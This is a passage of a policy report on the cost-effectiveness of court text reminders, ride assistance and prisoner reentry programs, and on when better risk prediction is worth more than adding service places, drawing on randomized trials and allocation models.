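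Sign-up rules can affect a reminder program's reach even more than phone records do. When Pew surveyed state court systems in 2024, 18 states and Washington, D.C., had statewide reminder programs, and 10 more states had programs covering some areas. Fourteen of the states and Washington required people to sign up, while six enrolled them automatically. Automatic enrollment reached 90 percent of eligible cases in Arizona and 72 percent in New Mexico. Among the opt-in states that reported figures, the share ranged from 30 percent in Alaska to 2 percent in Pennsylvania.

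If reminders worked as well as they did in Santa Clara, they would prevent about 225 warrants per 10,000 people with a court date at Arizona's enrollment rate, and 5 at Pennsylvania's. Even 5 may be an overestimate, since people organized enough to sign up are probably less likely to forget. Currin reports that the number of reminders in Colorado rose from 56,000 to 224,000 after the state switched to automatic enrollment.

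The fixed costs of a reminder program don't shrink when few people enroll. Eight states gave the Pew Charitable Trusts figures for their programs, which cost $35,000 to $600,000 to set up and $720 to $70,000 a year to run. At the top of that range, a program that prevents 5 warrants a year would be a bad purchase. Pew's *Investments in Text Reminders Bring State Courts Big Gains* cites an ideas42 estimate of less than 50 cents per eligible case for statewide programs. That estimate assumes there are enough cases to spread the cost.

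Many counties already send reminders, so they can't get the same gain by paying for them again. Dane County sends them, but defendants there have to opt in, and as of October 2025 they had attended every hearing so far in only 64 percent of open cases. Currin, who wrote the review to persuade the county to change its procedures, recommends enrolling defendants automatically, checking their phone numbers at every hearing and adding the consequences of missing court to the state's texts. A county that already sends reminders should judge these changes by how many more people they reach and how many more missed hearings they prevent.

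Reminding defendants also doesn't prevent the many hearings that are wasted because someone else is absent. Currin cites a ten-year study of Philadelphia in which a defendant missed court in 19 percent of cases, while a police officer, witness, lawyer or other necessary person missed it in 53 percent. A court that has paid for a texting system could add those people cheaply.

### Rides and other help

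If people miss court because they lack a ride, paying for the ride might work where a text doesn't. Brough and colleagues tested this with 468 people who were leaving jail in Seattle and faced misdemeanor charges. Staff handed out transit cards on randomly chosen days, and people released on other days formed the comparison group. The first cards carried $15, which half of the recipients used up within 22 days, although the average hearing was 27 days away. Later cards gave two to three months of free travel.

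The cards did not reduce missed court dates. Forty-seven percent of people with a card missed their first pretrial hearing, compared with 42 percent of people without one. With the longer pass, the figure was 49 percent in both groups. One of the 12 comparisons showed a significant 10-point increase in warrants over the whole case for people with a card. Chance is a likely explanation, since free travel is unlikely to make people skip court.

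The pandemic stopped the trial well short of the planned 4,000 people, so its results can't rule out a useful effect. The 95 percent interval extends to a 6-point reduction in missed first hearings for all the cards, and to a 15-point reduction for the longer pass. The researchers calculate that even at those limits, the program would cost at least $900 per missed date avoided, or $500 with the longer pass alone. Text reminders would be far cheaper. People with the longer pass averaged 77 trips in 60 days, so it may be worth its cost for getting to work or the doctor.

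Seattle's court is downtown, with good bus and rail service, so the result there is weak evidence about a rural county with no buses. J-PAL's *Lowered Failure to Appear in Criminal Cases Through Free Rideshare Transportation* describes a planned pilot in Cambridge and Malden, Massachusetts, that would offer about 400 defendants free rides through an app and compare them with 400 others. Evidence from vaccination is discouraging. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a large study in which reminders raised uptake but adding free rides did not raise it further.

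Letting people change the date is another way to help with work and childcare. In Emanuel and Ho's trial, one group received only reminders, sent two weeks, one week and one day ahead. According to J-PAL's *Costs of Failure to Appear for Arraignment*, a second group got the same texts with an invitation to write back to court staff with questions. Missed dates fell by a little over 8 points in both groups. People who could write to staff rescheduled more often, while those who got only reminders more often came on the original day. The plain reminders therefore prevented as many absences with fewer rescheduled hearings, which take staff time.

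## What do reentry services achieve, and at what cost?

Reentry services help people leaving jail or prison, whereas court reminders help people whose cases are still open. They include temporary paid jobs, help with housing, treatment for addiction or mental illness, classes that begin before release, and caseworkers who plan the first months outside. Most of the large trials enrolled people coming out of state prisons, often with long criminal records, rather than people leaving a county jail after a few days.

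The main outcome is also different. It is recidivism, a return to crime, which researchers measure by new arrests, new convictions or returns to jail or prison. These measures can give different results, because someone on parole (supervision after prison) can go back to prison for breaking a curfew without committing a new crime. Doleac, an economist who reviewed the research in 2018, reports that two-thirds of people released from prison in the United States are rearrested within three years.

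Reentry services pay for staff, and sometimes for wages or rent, so they cost far more per person than a set of text reminders, which costs about 60 cents. *An Economic Evaluation of the Serious and Violent Offender Reentry Initiative* (2009) put the extra cost of services before release at $658 per person in Pennsylvania and $3,480 in a South Carolina program for juveniles. Texas A&M researchers estimated about $10,000 per participant for a program in Williamson County, Texas, that gives people up to 18 months to complete a personal plan and then clears their records.

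Official figures may overstate what reentry programs achieve. Governor of California's *NEW REPORT* (2025) announced that men in the state's community reentry programs were 34 percent less likely to reoffend, and women 44 percent less likely. But those figures compare participants with the overall rate for people leaving state prisons, and people who join a program may be more determined to stay out of trouble, or easier to help, than people who don't. The Texas trial was randomized, but its headline figures (48 percent less likely to be arrested, 36 fewer days in jail) describe the program's graduates, who would probably have done better than the dropouts anyway. A fair test counts everyone assigned to the program, as the Santa Clara reminder trial did.

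### Temporary jobs in New York

The Center for Employment Opportunities (CEO) in New York City gives people on parole a paid job almost as soon as they enroll. During the trial, participants took a five-day class and then joined crews of about six, who worked for city and state agencies under a CEO supervisor. They worked four days a week and were paid at the end of each day. On the fifth day they met coaches who helped them look for permanent work. The crew jobs lasted about nine weeks on average.

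*More Than a Job* (Redcross, Millenky and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial that randomly assigned 568 people to this program and 409 to a shorter class and a room with computers for job hunting. Participants averaged seven previous convictions and five years in state prison. The researchers followed them for three years through official records.

| Within three years | Everyone: program | Everyone: comparison | Released in past three months: program | Released in past three months: comparison |
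|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 48.1% | 52.8% | 49.1% | 59.1% |
| Convicted of a new crime | 43.1% | 48.8% | 44.0% | 56.7% |
| Held in jail or prison | 58.1% | 65.0% | 60.2% | 71.3% |

The only result in the full-sample table that is significant at the usual 5 percent level (the researchers use 10 percent) is the fall in the share held in jail or prison. That fall came almost entirely from jail; about a third of each group went back to prison. The average time behind bars fell only from 187 days to 173, which could easily be chance.

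The results look better for the 385 people who enrolled within three months of leaving prison, the group that CEO designed its program for. For people who had been out longer, the researchers found no significant effect on recidivism. But the difference between the two groups was not significant for any outcome in the table, only for a few narrower ones such as misdemeanor convictions. So the trial gives some reason to enroll people early, but a weaker one than the two groups' separate results suggest.

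Participants were much more likely to have a job while the crew jobs lasted, but after the first year only about 30 percent of each group had a job covered by state records in any quarter. The effect on crime lasted longer. In the first year, 34.6 percent of recently released participants got into trouble, compared with 46.5 percent of the comparison group, and a gap remained after three years.

### The same idea in four other cities

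Soon after the New York trial began, the Transitional Jobs Reentry Demonstration tested temporary jobs in Chicago, Detroit, Milwaukee and St. Paul. *Returning to Work After Prison* (Jacobs 2012) gives the final results. Researchers randomly assigned about 1,800 men who had left prison in the previous 90 days to either a program with a temporary job or one that only helped them look for work. The jobs were in places such as Goodwill shops and recycling plants.

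As in New York, employment rose sharply and then fell back when the jobs ended. Recidivism didn't improve. Over two years, police arrested 55.2 percent of the men who had been offered a job and 51.8 percent of the others, and 49.9 percent of each group went back to prison. The 95 percent interval for the difference in arrests runs from about 1 percentage point fewer to 8 points more. For prison, a rough interval runs about 4.6 points either side of zero, so a modest benefit there is still possible.

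Results differed across the four cities. In the second year, prison admissions were 7.4 percentage points lower for the jobs group in Chicago and 7.9 points higher in Detroit. An evaluator who studied only one of those two cities would have recommended the program or warned against it, depending on the city. Jacobs found no convincing explanation for either result and suspects chance, since each city's sample had only a few hundred men.

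The St. Paul results depend on the measure used. Fewer men in the jobs group than in the comparison group went to prison for breaking parole rules, but more were arrested in the second year. Jacobs suggests that some men in the comparison group would have been arrested later if parole officers had not already sent them back to prison. Close to 80 percent of each group had an arrest, conviction or prison admission over the two years.

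### Programs that offer more than a job

Many people leaving prison also need treatment, housing or help with family problems, so other programs combine several services. In Milwaukee, the state corrections department began working with prisoners about six months before release, then offered them up to six months of subsidized work. *An Experimental Evaluation of a Comprehensive Employment-Oriented Prisoner Re-entry Program* (Cook, Kang and colleagues, 2014) tested the program on 236 high-risk prisoners with a history of violence or gang involvement.

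Participants' median earnings in the first year were $2,200 higher than the comparison group's, and participants were significantly less likely to be arrested. Within a year, 22 percent of them returned to prison, compared with 26 percent of the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 percentage points lower for participants to 7 points higher.

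The sample was also small enough that random assignment left the groups uneven. According to CrimeSolutions, a federal website that rates criminal justice programs, 58 percent of the program group had been in a gang, compared with 66 percent of the comparison group. That difference wasn't significant either, but it favors the program. Cook and colleagues themselves doubt whether the effect on crime was large enough to cover the cost.

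Larger trials of combined services have mostly found no reduction in recidivism. *Evaluation of Seven Second Chance Act Adult Demonstration Programs* (D'Amico and Kim 2018) followed 966 people for 30 months in federally funded reentry programs. Participants had higher employment and earnings than the comparison group, but their recidivism was no lower. They had somewhat more arrests and convictions, perhaps because closer supervision made them more likely to be caught. A trial of this size, split evenly between the two groups, could miss a 5-percentage-point fall in arrests.

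*Prisons as Schools for Change* (2025) reports a trial that randomly offered some of 551 Illinois prisoners a place in a prison devoted to life skills. The offer didn't significantly reduce recidivism, and it had no major effect on occupational licensing or on where people lived afterwards. The Heritage Foundation's *Studies Cast Doubt on Effectiveness of Prisoner Reentry Programs* cites another large randomized trial, of the federal Reintegration of Ex-Offenders program, which also found no benefit.

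Some results are better. The Department of Labor's *Enhanced Transitional Jobs Demonstration Evaluation Final Report* (2018) covers seven programs that added services to temporary jobs. The three that served people leaving prison reduced imprisonment among participants at higher risk of reoffending. Across all seven, participants earned about $700 more than the comparison group in the last year of a 30-month follow-up.

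*An Evaluation of the Minnesota Comprehensive Offender Reentry Plan (MCORP) Pilot Project* (Duwe 2013) also reported lower recidivism, in this case from a plan under which prison caseworkers and supervision agents outside coordinated their help. Duwe was the corrections department's own research director. Cook and colleagues left the trial out of their comparison because the evaluation excluded 63 percent of the program group and 52 percent of the comparison group after random assignment. Exclusions that large and uneven may have left two groups that were no longer alike. McNeeley (2018) found that another Minnesota program, also tested in a randomized trial, reduced costs, but not under all the assumptions tested.

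Problems of this kind may be common. In *Which prisoner reentry programs work?*, Doleac, Temple and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed data from three randomized trials of reentry programs and reached substantially different conclusions from the original researchers in two of them. They point out that data collection and analysis can reintroduce the biases that random assignment removes. A county therefore needs more evidence than the word "randomized" in a program's brochure.

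The older trials are no more encouraging. Cook and colleagues list the change in the share of people arrested, usually over the first year:

| Trial | Help offered | Change in share arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, 1970s | Job placement | +1.9 points |
| Georgia, 1970s | Job placement | +0.4 points |
| Texas, 1970s | Job placement | −1.5 points |
| Florida, 1970s | Work outside prison before release | +3.7 points (two years) |
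| National Supported Work, aged 26 or under | 12 to 18 months of subsidized work | 0.0 points |
| National Supported Work, over 26 | 12 to 18 months of subsidized work | −8.0 points |
| Southern California, 2014 | Job-readiness course and placement | −4.2 points |

Cook and colleagues mark none of these changes as statistically significant. The 8-point fall among older workers comes from a later reanalysis that combined former prisoners with drug users and young dropouts.

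A service can improve outcomes other than recidivism. In a randomized trial in Alameda County, California, a treatment program for people with both mental illness and addiction reduced days in psychiatric hospitals but not arrests or convictions, according to CrimeSolutions. A health department might reasonably fund such a program even if a sheriff wouldn't.

### Why some programs might work

If CEO's program and the Midwestern ones had been equally effective, a gap this large between their effects on arrests would occur only about one time in 25, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The follow-up periods did differ, though.

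Early enrollment can't explain the gap by itself, because the Midwestern programs took only men who had left prison within 90 days and still had no effect. Employment can't either, since both sets of programs raised it sharply. In Milwaukee, half of the comparison group earned less than $500 in the year, and nobody in the program group earned enough to keep a family out of poverty. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Comprehensive Re-entry Program on Employment and Recidivism* concludes that the program's reduction in arrests probably didn't come from making crime less worthwhile financially.

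Redcross and colleagues suggest that CEO's small crews mattered because participants spent their days with a supervisor who could act as a mentor. In a survey, CEO participants were more likely than the comparison group to feel connected to staff. None of the Midwestern programs used crews like these. The explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because no trial has randomly assigned people to crews or individual placements. Men in the Midwestern comparison groups also generally got more help finding work than their counterparts in New York, which would make any benefit from the jobs harder to see.

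Some criminologists think programs have to change how people think about risk, anger and crime. They recommend cognitive behavioral therapy, in which participants practice noticing and changing the thoughts that lead them into trouble. CEO's supervisors may have done something similar informally. These trials can't isolate the therapy's effect, because the programs that included it also provided jobs, treatment or casework.

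More intensive reentry services don't reliably work better. Doleac, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2018), suspects that expensive programs with many parts try to do too much to do any of it well. Doleac sees more promise in a cheaper option, court-issued certificates of rehabilitation that job applicants can show to employers. One study found that these certificates helped people with felony convictions get work.

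Participants' risk of reoffending seems to matter more consistently. CEO cut the reconviction rate by 12.8 percentage points among participants with four or more previous convictions, but had no significant effect on those with fewer. The Department of Labor's programs also did better with higher-risk people. Researchers often test several subgroups, though, and some will show an effect by chance.

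Who runs the program may also matter. *Concordance Evaluation* (2026), a draft report from the research organization NORC, observes that reentry programs often look promising in closely controlled studies but rarely in ordinary use. CEO had long experience with temporary jobs for former prisoners, while some of the Midwestern programs were new to the work. A county that copies CEO's design would also start without that experience.

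### The cost of keeping one person out of jail

CEO's program cost $4,807 per person, including about $1,000 in wages. The comparison group also received services, from CEO and elsewhere, so the extra cost was $3,603. The table divides that extra cost by each effect. It includes Jacobs's trial for contrast, assuming that the jobs in that trial cost the same.

| Program and outcome | Effect | Cost per person spared | Range from the 95% interval |
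|---|---|---|---|
| CEO, held in jail or prison (three years) | −6.9 points | $52,000 | $28,000 to $450,000 |
| CEO, arrested (three years) | −4.7 points | $77,000 | $33,000 to no one spared |
| Midwest, returned to prison (two years) | 0.0 points | No one spared | $78,000 to no one spared |
| Midwest, arrested (two years) | +3.4 points | No one spared | $360,000 to no one spared |

The cost-effectiveness of a reentry program depends on whether an evaluator counts arrests or people arrested. Participants in the Center for Employment Opportunities (CEO) program averaged 1.06 arrests each, compared with 1.18 in the comparison group, at a cost of about $30,000 per arrest avoided. Sparing one person any arrest cost more than twice as much, because that measure leaves out the repeat arrests the program prevented.

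Redcross and colleagues estimate that CEO returned $2.36 in benefits for every dollar spent and left taxpayers $4,075 ahead per participant, although even $30,000 is a lot to pay to avoid one arrest. The largest benefit, $4,576, was the value of the work that crews did for public agencies. That is more than the program's extra cost, so on these figures the program would have paid for itself even if it had prevented no crime.

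The rest of the calculation depends heavily on whether prisons close. The researchers value a year of prison avoided at $47,000, which assumes that New York State shuts prisons as the number of prisoners falls. If it doesn't, they put the saving at about $10,000. The table shows the result recalculated under each assumption, using the terms from the second section.

| Assumption | Government's gain or loss per person | MVPF |
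|---|---|---|
| Crew work counted, prisons close | $4,075 gain | Infinite |
| Crew work counted, prisons stay open | $2,240 gain | Infinite |
| Crew work left out, prisons close | $500 loss | 1.7 |
| Crew work left out, prisons stay open | $2,340 loss | 0.4 |

The last two MVPFs are somewhat low because the benefits leave out most of the wages participants earned on the crews. Leaving out the value of the crews' work altogether is also harsh, but it is right for a county whose agencies wouldn't otherwise have paid anyone to do those jobs.

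A county would also receive little of the prison saving, which goes to the state. Of the $2,912 in criminal justice savings per participant, at most $580 came from police, courts and jails.

### When a few crimes decide the answer

Redcross and colleagues estimate that reduced crime saved $8,112 per participant among people who had recently left prison. About half of that, $4,026, is savings on prison terms for new crimes. But such terms were rare, with about 25 admissions among the 225 people in the program group and about 20 among the 160 in the comparison group. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 8 fewer admissions per 100 people in the program group to 5 more. Roughly half of the $4,026 comes from the shorter average sentence that the researchers assigned to the program group's crimes, 946 days against 1,095. If a handful of cases had turned out differently, most of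 the saving could have disappeared.

Violent crime makes this problem worse because each crime costs so much. Redcross and colleagues put the cost to victims at $480 for each of the least serious crimes and at zero for drug crimes, so preventing 100 minor thefts among 1,000 people would count as a benefit of $48 per person. If a shooting costs society $1 million (an illustrative figure), preventing ten shootings among 1,000 people would be worth $10,000 per person.

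*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of READI Chicago, which offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job with cognitive behavioral therapy. It wasn't strictly a reentry service, since it chose men for that risk and not because they had just left prison. The trial covered 2,456 men, and 55 percent of those offered a place started the program. Over 20 months there were 11 shooting and homicide victimizations for every 100 men in the comparison group, a rate high enough for prevention to matter.

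The trial's main outcome, an index of serious violence, showed no significant change. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell steeply, though that result wasn't conclusive either. Because each shooting is so costly to society, the estimated social benefits were still well above the program's cost.

Chance alone can change such an estimate substantially. Suppose a trial compares two groups of 1,000 men, each group is expected to suffer 110 shootings and homicides, and the program being tested has no effect. If shootings occur independently, the groups' totals will differ by at least ten about half the time. With each shooting or homicide valued at $1 million, about half of such trials would show a gain or loss of at least $10,000 per man. Real shootings often lead to others, so the true differences would be larger.

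A program like READI may still be worth funding, because even a small chance of preventing many shootings is very valuable. But a county should ask for the cost-benefit estimate both with and without violent crimes, and for the number of cases that account for the difference.

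## When is better prediction worth more than more services?

A county can buy both a risk score and a service, use the score to decide who gets the service, and divide its budget between better predictions and more places. Perdomo (2024) gives a simple model of that decision in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*. In the model, a planner who can serve only a limited share of a population predicts how much each person would gain from a place, then gives the places to the people with the highest predictions. Extra money can pay for a better predictor, more places or a better service.

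### The prediction-access ratio

In the plainest version of the model, the benefit of a place varies between people along a bell curve. The average benefit across the whole population is then

share served × average benefit of a place + γ × spread × h

The spread is the standard deviation of the benefit. γ (gamma) is the square root of the share of that variation that the predictor explains. h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff for getting a place, which is 0.103 when 5 percent of people get one. A lottery would achieve the part before the plus sign, and prediction adds the rest. The added part is zero if everyone would gain equally, because then it doesn't matter whom the planner picks.

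Suppose 10,000 people leave a county's jail each year and the county has caseworkers for 500 of them. A place with a caseworker is worth $4,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $4,000. The predictor explains 4 percent of the variation in that value, so γ is 0.2.

| Plan | Total benefit | Gain over the current plan |
|---|---|---|
| 500 places by lottery | $2.00 million | −$825,000 |
| 500 places, current predictor | $2.83 million | |
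| 600 places, current predictor | $3.35 million | $528,000 |
| 500 places, predictor that explains 9% | $3.24 million | $413,000 |
| 500 places, each worth $400 more | $3.03 million | $200,000 |

Perdomo's prediction-access ratio is the gain from more places divided by the gain from better prediction. Here it is about 1.3, which means the extra places do more good. To account for cost, Perdomo multiplies the ratio by the cost of the better predictor over the cost of the extra places, and the predictor is the better buy if the result is below 1. If 100 more places cost $400,000, the improvement in prediction would have to cost less than about $313,000, or $31 for each person leaving jail.

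Scarcity favors adding places over improving prediction, because a new place gives somebody the whole benefit of the service, while a better predictor only replaces one person with another who would gain somewhat more. When fewer than about 5 percent of people get a place, the ratio of the gain from a small increase in the share served to the gain from an equal increase in γ is roughly γ divided by the share served. The ratio is higher if the average benefit is large compared with the spread. With places for 1 percent of people and a predictor that explains 1 percent of the variation, γ is 0.1 and the ratio is about 10, so more places are the better buy unless a step in capacity costs more than ten times as much as an equal step in prediction.

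Improving prediction is worth more than adding places when the predictor is poor relative to the number of places it has to fill, or when better data are cheap. In a version of the model where each person either benefits or doesn't, Perdomo advises adding places until there are nearly enough for everyone who would benefit, and only then improving the predictor.

All this assumes that the planner knows the costs, that the service helps most people who get it, and that the predictor estimates how much each person would benefit. The last assumption rarely holds for courts, whose scores estimate risk. The second can also fail. *Legal aid eligibility and court outcomes* (2026) found that refusing legal aid to defendants in New South Wales, Australia, did not worsen their court results. It attributes the weak performance of publicly funded lawyers to a limited budget, which can pay for good help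 for a few people or minimal help for many. If a service does nothing, adding places wastes money, however well the agency fills them.

### Why a rough predictor goes a long way

In Perdomo's formula, the gain from prediction grows with γ, the square root of the share of variation explained. A predictor that explains 4 percent of the variation delivers a fifth of the gain from a perfect one. Delivering two fifths requires explaining 16 percent, and three fifths requires 36 percent. Without a predictor, the planner gives places to people who plainly don't need them and passes over others who plainly do. Even crude data can correct many of those mistakes. Later refinements mostly reorder people near the cutoff, who would gain similar amounts from a place.

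In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) model a planner who wants to find the worst-off people rather than those who would benefit most. They call prediction "a first and last-mile effort" because small improvements in it matter most when the predictor explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need. In the second case, each remaining error excludes someone who should have had a place. Between those extremes, where most agencies operate, adding one percentage point of capacity finds more of the worst-off than explaining one more percentage point of variation.

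A planner doesn't need much data to fill places well, either. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Hardt and Casacuberta, 2026) shows that choosing which groups to serve takes roughly a tenth as much data as estimating the service's effect on every group. This holds if the planner accepts a result within 10 percent of the best possible and not too many groups sit right at the cutoff. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a planner who waits for better data can end up with a worse ranking, even as predictions about individuals improve, and that inequality drives the effect.

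### Finding jobseekers at risk in Germany

German employment offices want to identify the 15 percent or so of new jobseekers who will still be out of work a year later. In *Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation* (2026), Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues trained a model on German labor market records and asked how many of these people an office would find if it had places for 10 percent of jobseekers.

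| How the office fills 100 places per 1,000 jobseekers | At-risk people found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 15 |
| Model using existing records | 42 |
| Perfect prediction | 100 |

An office choosing at random would need 280 places to find 42 at-risk people, so the model is worth 180 extra places per 1,000 jobseekers. That is a large gain from records the government already had. But random choice is a weak comparison. Liu and colleagues point out that an agency without a predictive model would normally use rules about which categories of people come first, and some of those rules probably capture some of the same information.

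The 2025 study, which used earlier records on 274,515 jobseekers, shows that a complicated model may add little to a simple one. Its main model explained 15 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. A decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper and sorts each jobseeker with at most four questions found only 1 to 8 percent fewer of the people at risk. Adding places made a larger difference. With the main model, an office with places for 10 percent of jobseekers found 28 percent of those at risk, and one with places for 25 percent found 56 percent. To find three quarters of them, an office would have to screen about 40 percent of all jobseekers.

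These studies count it as a success when the office identifies an at-risk person, whether or not the help that follows shortens that person's unemployment.

### Break-even points from an agency's own data

Few agencies know what a better predictor would cost or how much it would improve. The 2026 German study comes with a software toolkit called rvp, for "relative value of prediction", which lets an agency simulate the choice on its own records. What it can answer depends on which costs the agency knows:

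- If it knows all the costs, how should it divide a fixed budget?
- If it knows the cost of one option, how much would the other have to improve results to match it?
- If it knows neither cost, how much more should it be willing to pay for one than for the other?

The German example of a break-even point concerns jobseekers over 35 whose records lack information about their last job, about 3 percent of cases. A caseworker could interview each of them for an hour to fill the gap, or use every four of those hours to serve one more person. The interviews are worth as much as serving more people only if they cut the model's prediction error for this group by at least 20 percent. A 17 percent cut would already make predictions for this group as accurate as those for jobseekers in general, so the interviews would have to make people with incomplete records easier to predict than jobseekers in general,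 which seems unlikely.

If the office interviews only people whose scores fall near the cutoff, a reduction in error of less than 5 percent is enough to justify interviewing them, because it no longer spends hours on people whose place was never in doubt. A court could likewise have staff look further into borderline cases only.

When the agency knows every cost, it can use the toolkit to split the budget directly. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a program in Ethiopia that pays poor households $100 a year. The program can only pay households it has surveyed, and each survey costs about $13. With a budget under $1.5 billion, the best plan is to survey some households and spend the rest on payments. With a larger budget, the best plan is to survey every household in the country.

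The toolkit also shows when the advice to add places no longer holds. Job training keeps people from looking for work while they attend, so it can delay work for someone who would have found a job quickly. As that harm grows relative to the benefit for people at high risk, adding places helps less and eventually does harm, while better prediction becomes more valuable. In a simulated program with places for only 1 percent of jobseekers, cutting the prediction error by 4 percent was worth as much as halving the harm.

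### Scoring people or picking places

An agency can also skip individual scores and send help to the schools or neighborhoods with the most need. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the state's dropout warning system, which uses more than 40 facts about each student. The system ranked students well, with about 97 percent of those rated low-risk graduating on time, compared with 70 percent of those rated high-risk. But a high-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating by an estimated average of only about 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 2-point decrease to a 12-point increase.

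The researchers then built one model with every available fact and another with only facts about the school and district, such as its size and local incomes. They used each model to pick the 11 percent of students with the highest predicted risk of dropping out. Of the students picked by the full model, 61 percent graduated, compared with 68 percent of those picked by the school and district model. Perdomo and Britton's team conclude that the cheaper school and district model would do as much good, because help that adds 5 percentage points to each student's chance of graduating would produce as many extra graduates in either group.

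That conclusion depends on help raising every student's chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points. If it does, choosing students by either method produces 50 more graduates per 1,000 students helped. If help instead leads one in eight would-be dropouts to graduate, choosing by individual scores produces 49 more graduates and choosing by school data produces 40. The study can't establish which assumption is closer to the truth. Perdomo and colleagues also acknowledge that their method neglects struggling students in good schools, and warn against applying the result to places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City.

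*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) uses a mathematical model to reach a more general result. Individual prediction works better than choosing whole schools, hospitals or neighborhoods only when these differ little from one another and the budget is large. If need is concentrated in a few places, an agency can find most of the people in need by going there. An example based on household incomes in school districts assumes that prediction uses a fifth of the budget and that local staff can skip the best-off 30 percent of students. Choosing districts worked better around Los Angeles and in New York State, and individual prediction worked better in Utah, where the districts are more alike.

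By contrast, better prediction could make eviction outreach in St. Louis much more effective. Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, compared sending canvassers to every rental property in the highest-risk neighborhoods with sending them only to properties that a model had flagged. High-risk properties were widely scattered, even though St. Louis is one of the most segregated cities in the United States and so ought to suit the neighborhood approach. In St. Louis County, about 25 percent of the flagged properties had an eviction filing in the next three months, compared with 0.5 percent of the rest. With enough money to canvass three whole neighborhoods in the county, visiting flagged properties would prevent an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 under the neighborhood approach. Those totals assume that a visit cuts the chance of eviction by 30 percent, which nobody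 measured, but a different percentage would not change the ratio between them.

Much of the disagreement comes from which costs each comparison includes. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt include the cost of prediction and assume local staff can avoid the best-off people at no cost. Mashiat and colleagues include the cost of every visit and of travel between neighborhoods, but not of building the model, and their neighborhood canvassers can't skip anyone. Eviction is also rare, so a canvasser without a list mostly visits people who aren't facing it. For a court, then, individual scores are more useful when the problem is uncommon, people at risk live all over the county and each contact is expensive. If many of the people who miss court sleep in the same two shelters, the county could put a caseworker in each shelter without scoring anybody.

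### Texts for everyone, rides for a few

Sending text reminders to 10,000 defendants costs $6,000 at 60 cents a case, which is what the Santa Clara program paid. Leaving out the half with the lowest risk would save $3,000, less than almost any scoring system costs to run, and some of the people left out would miss court because they got no reminder.

A text reminder program also produces a rough predictor of who will miss court. At the rates Chohlas-Wood and colleagues reported, the half of texted clients who didn't reply to confirm their first court date accounted for about 85 percent of the warrants issued on that date. A public defender with time for only some phone calls could call those clients first, at no extra cost for data.

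Rides, casework and reentry places cost enough that choosing whom to serve might be worthwhile. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) works through a $10,000 budget for ride vouchers, assuming that everyone who gets a voucher reaches court. Under that assumption, the people most likely to miss court gain most from a ride, so the planner needs only a risk score. But free travel did not reduce missed court dates in the Seattle transit trial, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

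A service can easily do the most good for someone who isn't at the highest risk. Suppose one defendant has a 60 percent chance of missing court because of an untreated addiction, and a ride voucher would lower it to 58 percent. Another has a 30 percent chance because the bus doesn't run early enough, and a voucher would lower it to 5 percent. Allocating the only voucher by risk score would give it to the first defendant, although it would do more than ten times as much good for the second.

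Ranking people by benefit per dollar can also favor some groups over others. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) applies that rule to court rides for clients of the Santa Clara public defender, assuming rides cost $5 a mile. The rule favors people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheaper. With an $80,000 budget, a county following it would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client. The county might accept somewhat more missed court dates to avoid that gap.

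### Do high-risk people benefit most?

The best evidence comes from outside the courts. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reanalyzed five randomized trials of grants to very poor families in India, subsidized jobs, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and licorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk of a bad outcome gained more on average, so choosing recipients by risk would do more good than choosing them by lottery. But gains varied widely among people with the same risk.

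To see what better information would be worth, the researchers let a model see part of the outcomes in advance, so that it could estimate each person's benefit accurately. Ranking people by benefit then did much better than ranking them by risk, even for a planner who cares most about the worst-off. Without those outcomes, the facts recorded in most of the trials weren't enough to estimate individual benefits well, so an agency with ordinary records will usually have to rank by risk as a rough substitute.

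For reentry services, the evidence leans toward serving people at high risk. *For Whom Does a Transitional Jobs Program Work?* (Zweig, Yahner and Redcross, 2011) divided participants in the New York trial of CEO's temporary jobs into low, medium and high risk of reoffending, and found that the program cut recidivism most in the high-risk group. This is the same trial in which people with four or more past convictions gained most, so it isn't independent confirmation. According to MDRC, the researchers defined risk by traits people had before the trial that were associated with reoffending during it. If they estimated that association from the trial's own comparison group, the method would tend to exaggerate the effect on high-risk people, since some comparison-group members would be classed as high-risk partly because they happened to reoffend.

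*The Role of Mandated Mental Health Treatment in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) found little sign that the effect of court-ordered treatment on reoffending depended on who received it. The estimated effects were slightly larger for repeat offenders, women and younger people, but not by enough to rule out chance. If everyone gains about the same from a service, even perfect predictions would hardly improve the choice of who gets it, and the money should go to serving more people.

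If CEO's results by number of convictions are right, we can roughly estimate what targeting is worth. Suppose a county has 50 places in a similar program. If it filled them at random from people like those in the trial, there would be about 3 fewer reconvictions, since the overall reduction was 5.7 percentage points. If all 50 participants had four or more past convictions, the reduction would be 12.8 points, or about 6 fewer reconvictions. Getting the same result with random selection would take about 62 more places, which would cost about $224,000 at $3,603 each. The county can get this gain, if it is real, by counting the convictions in each person's file, so a machine-learning model would have to improve on that count to justify its cost.

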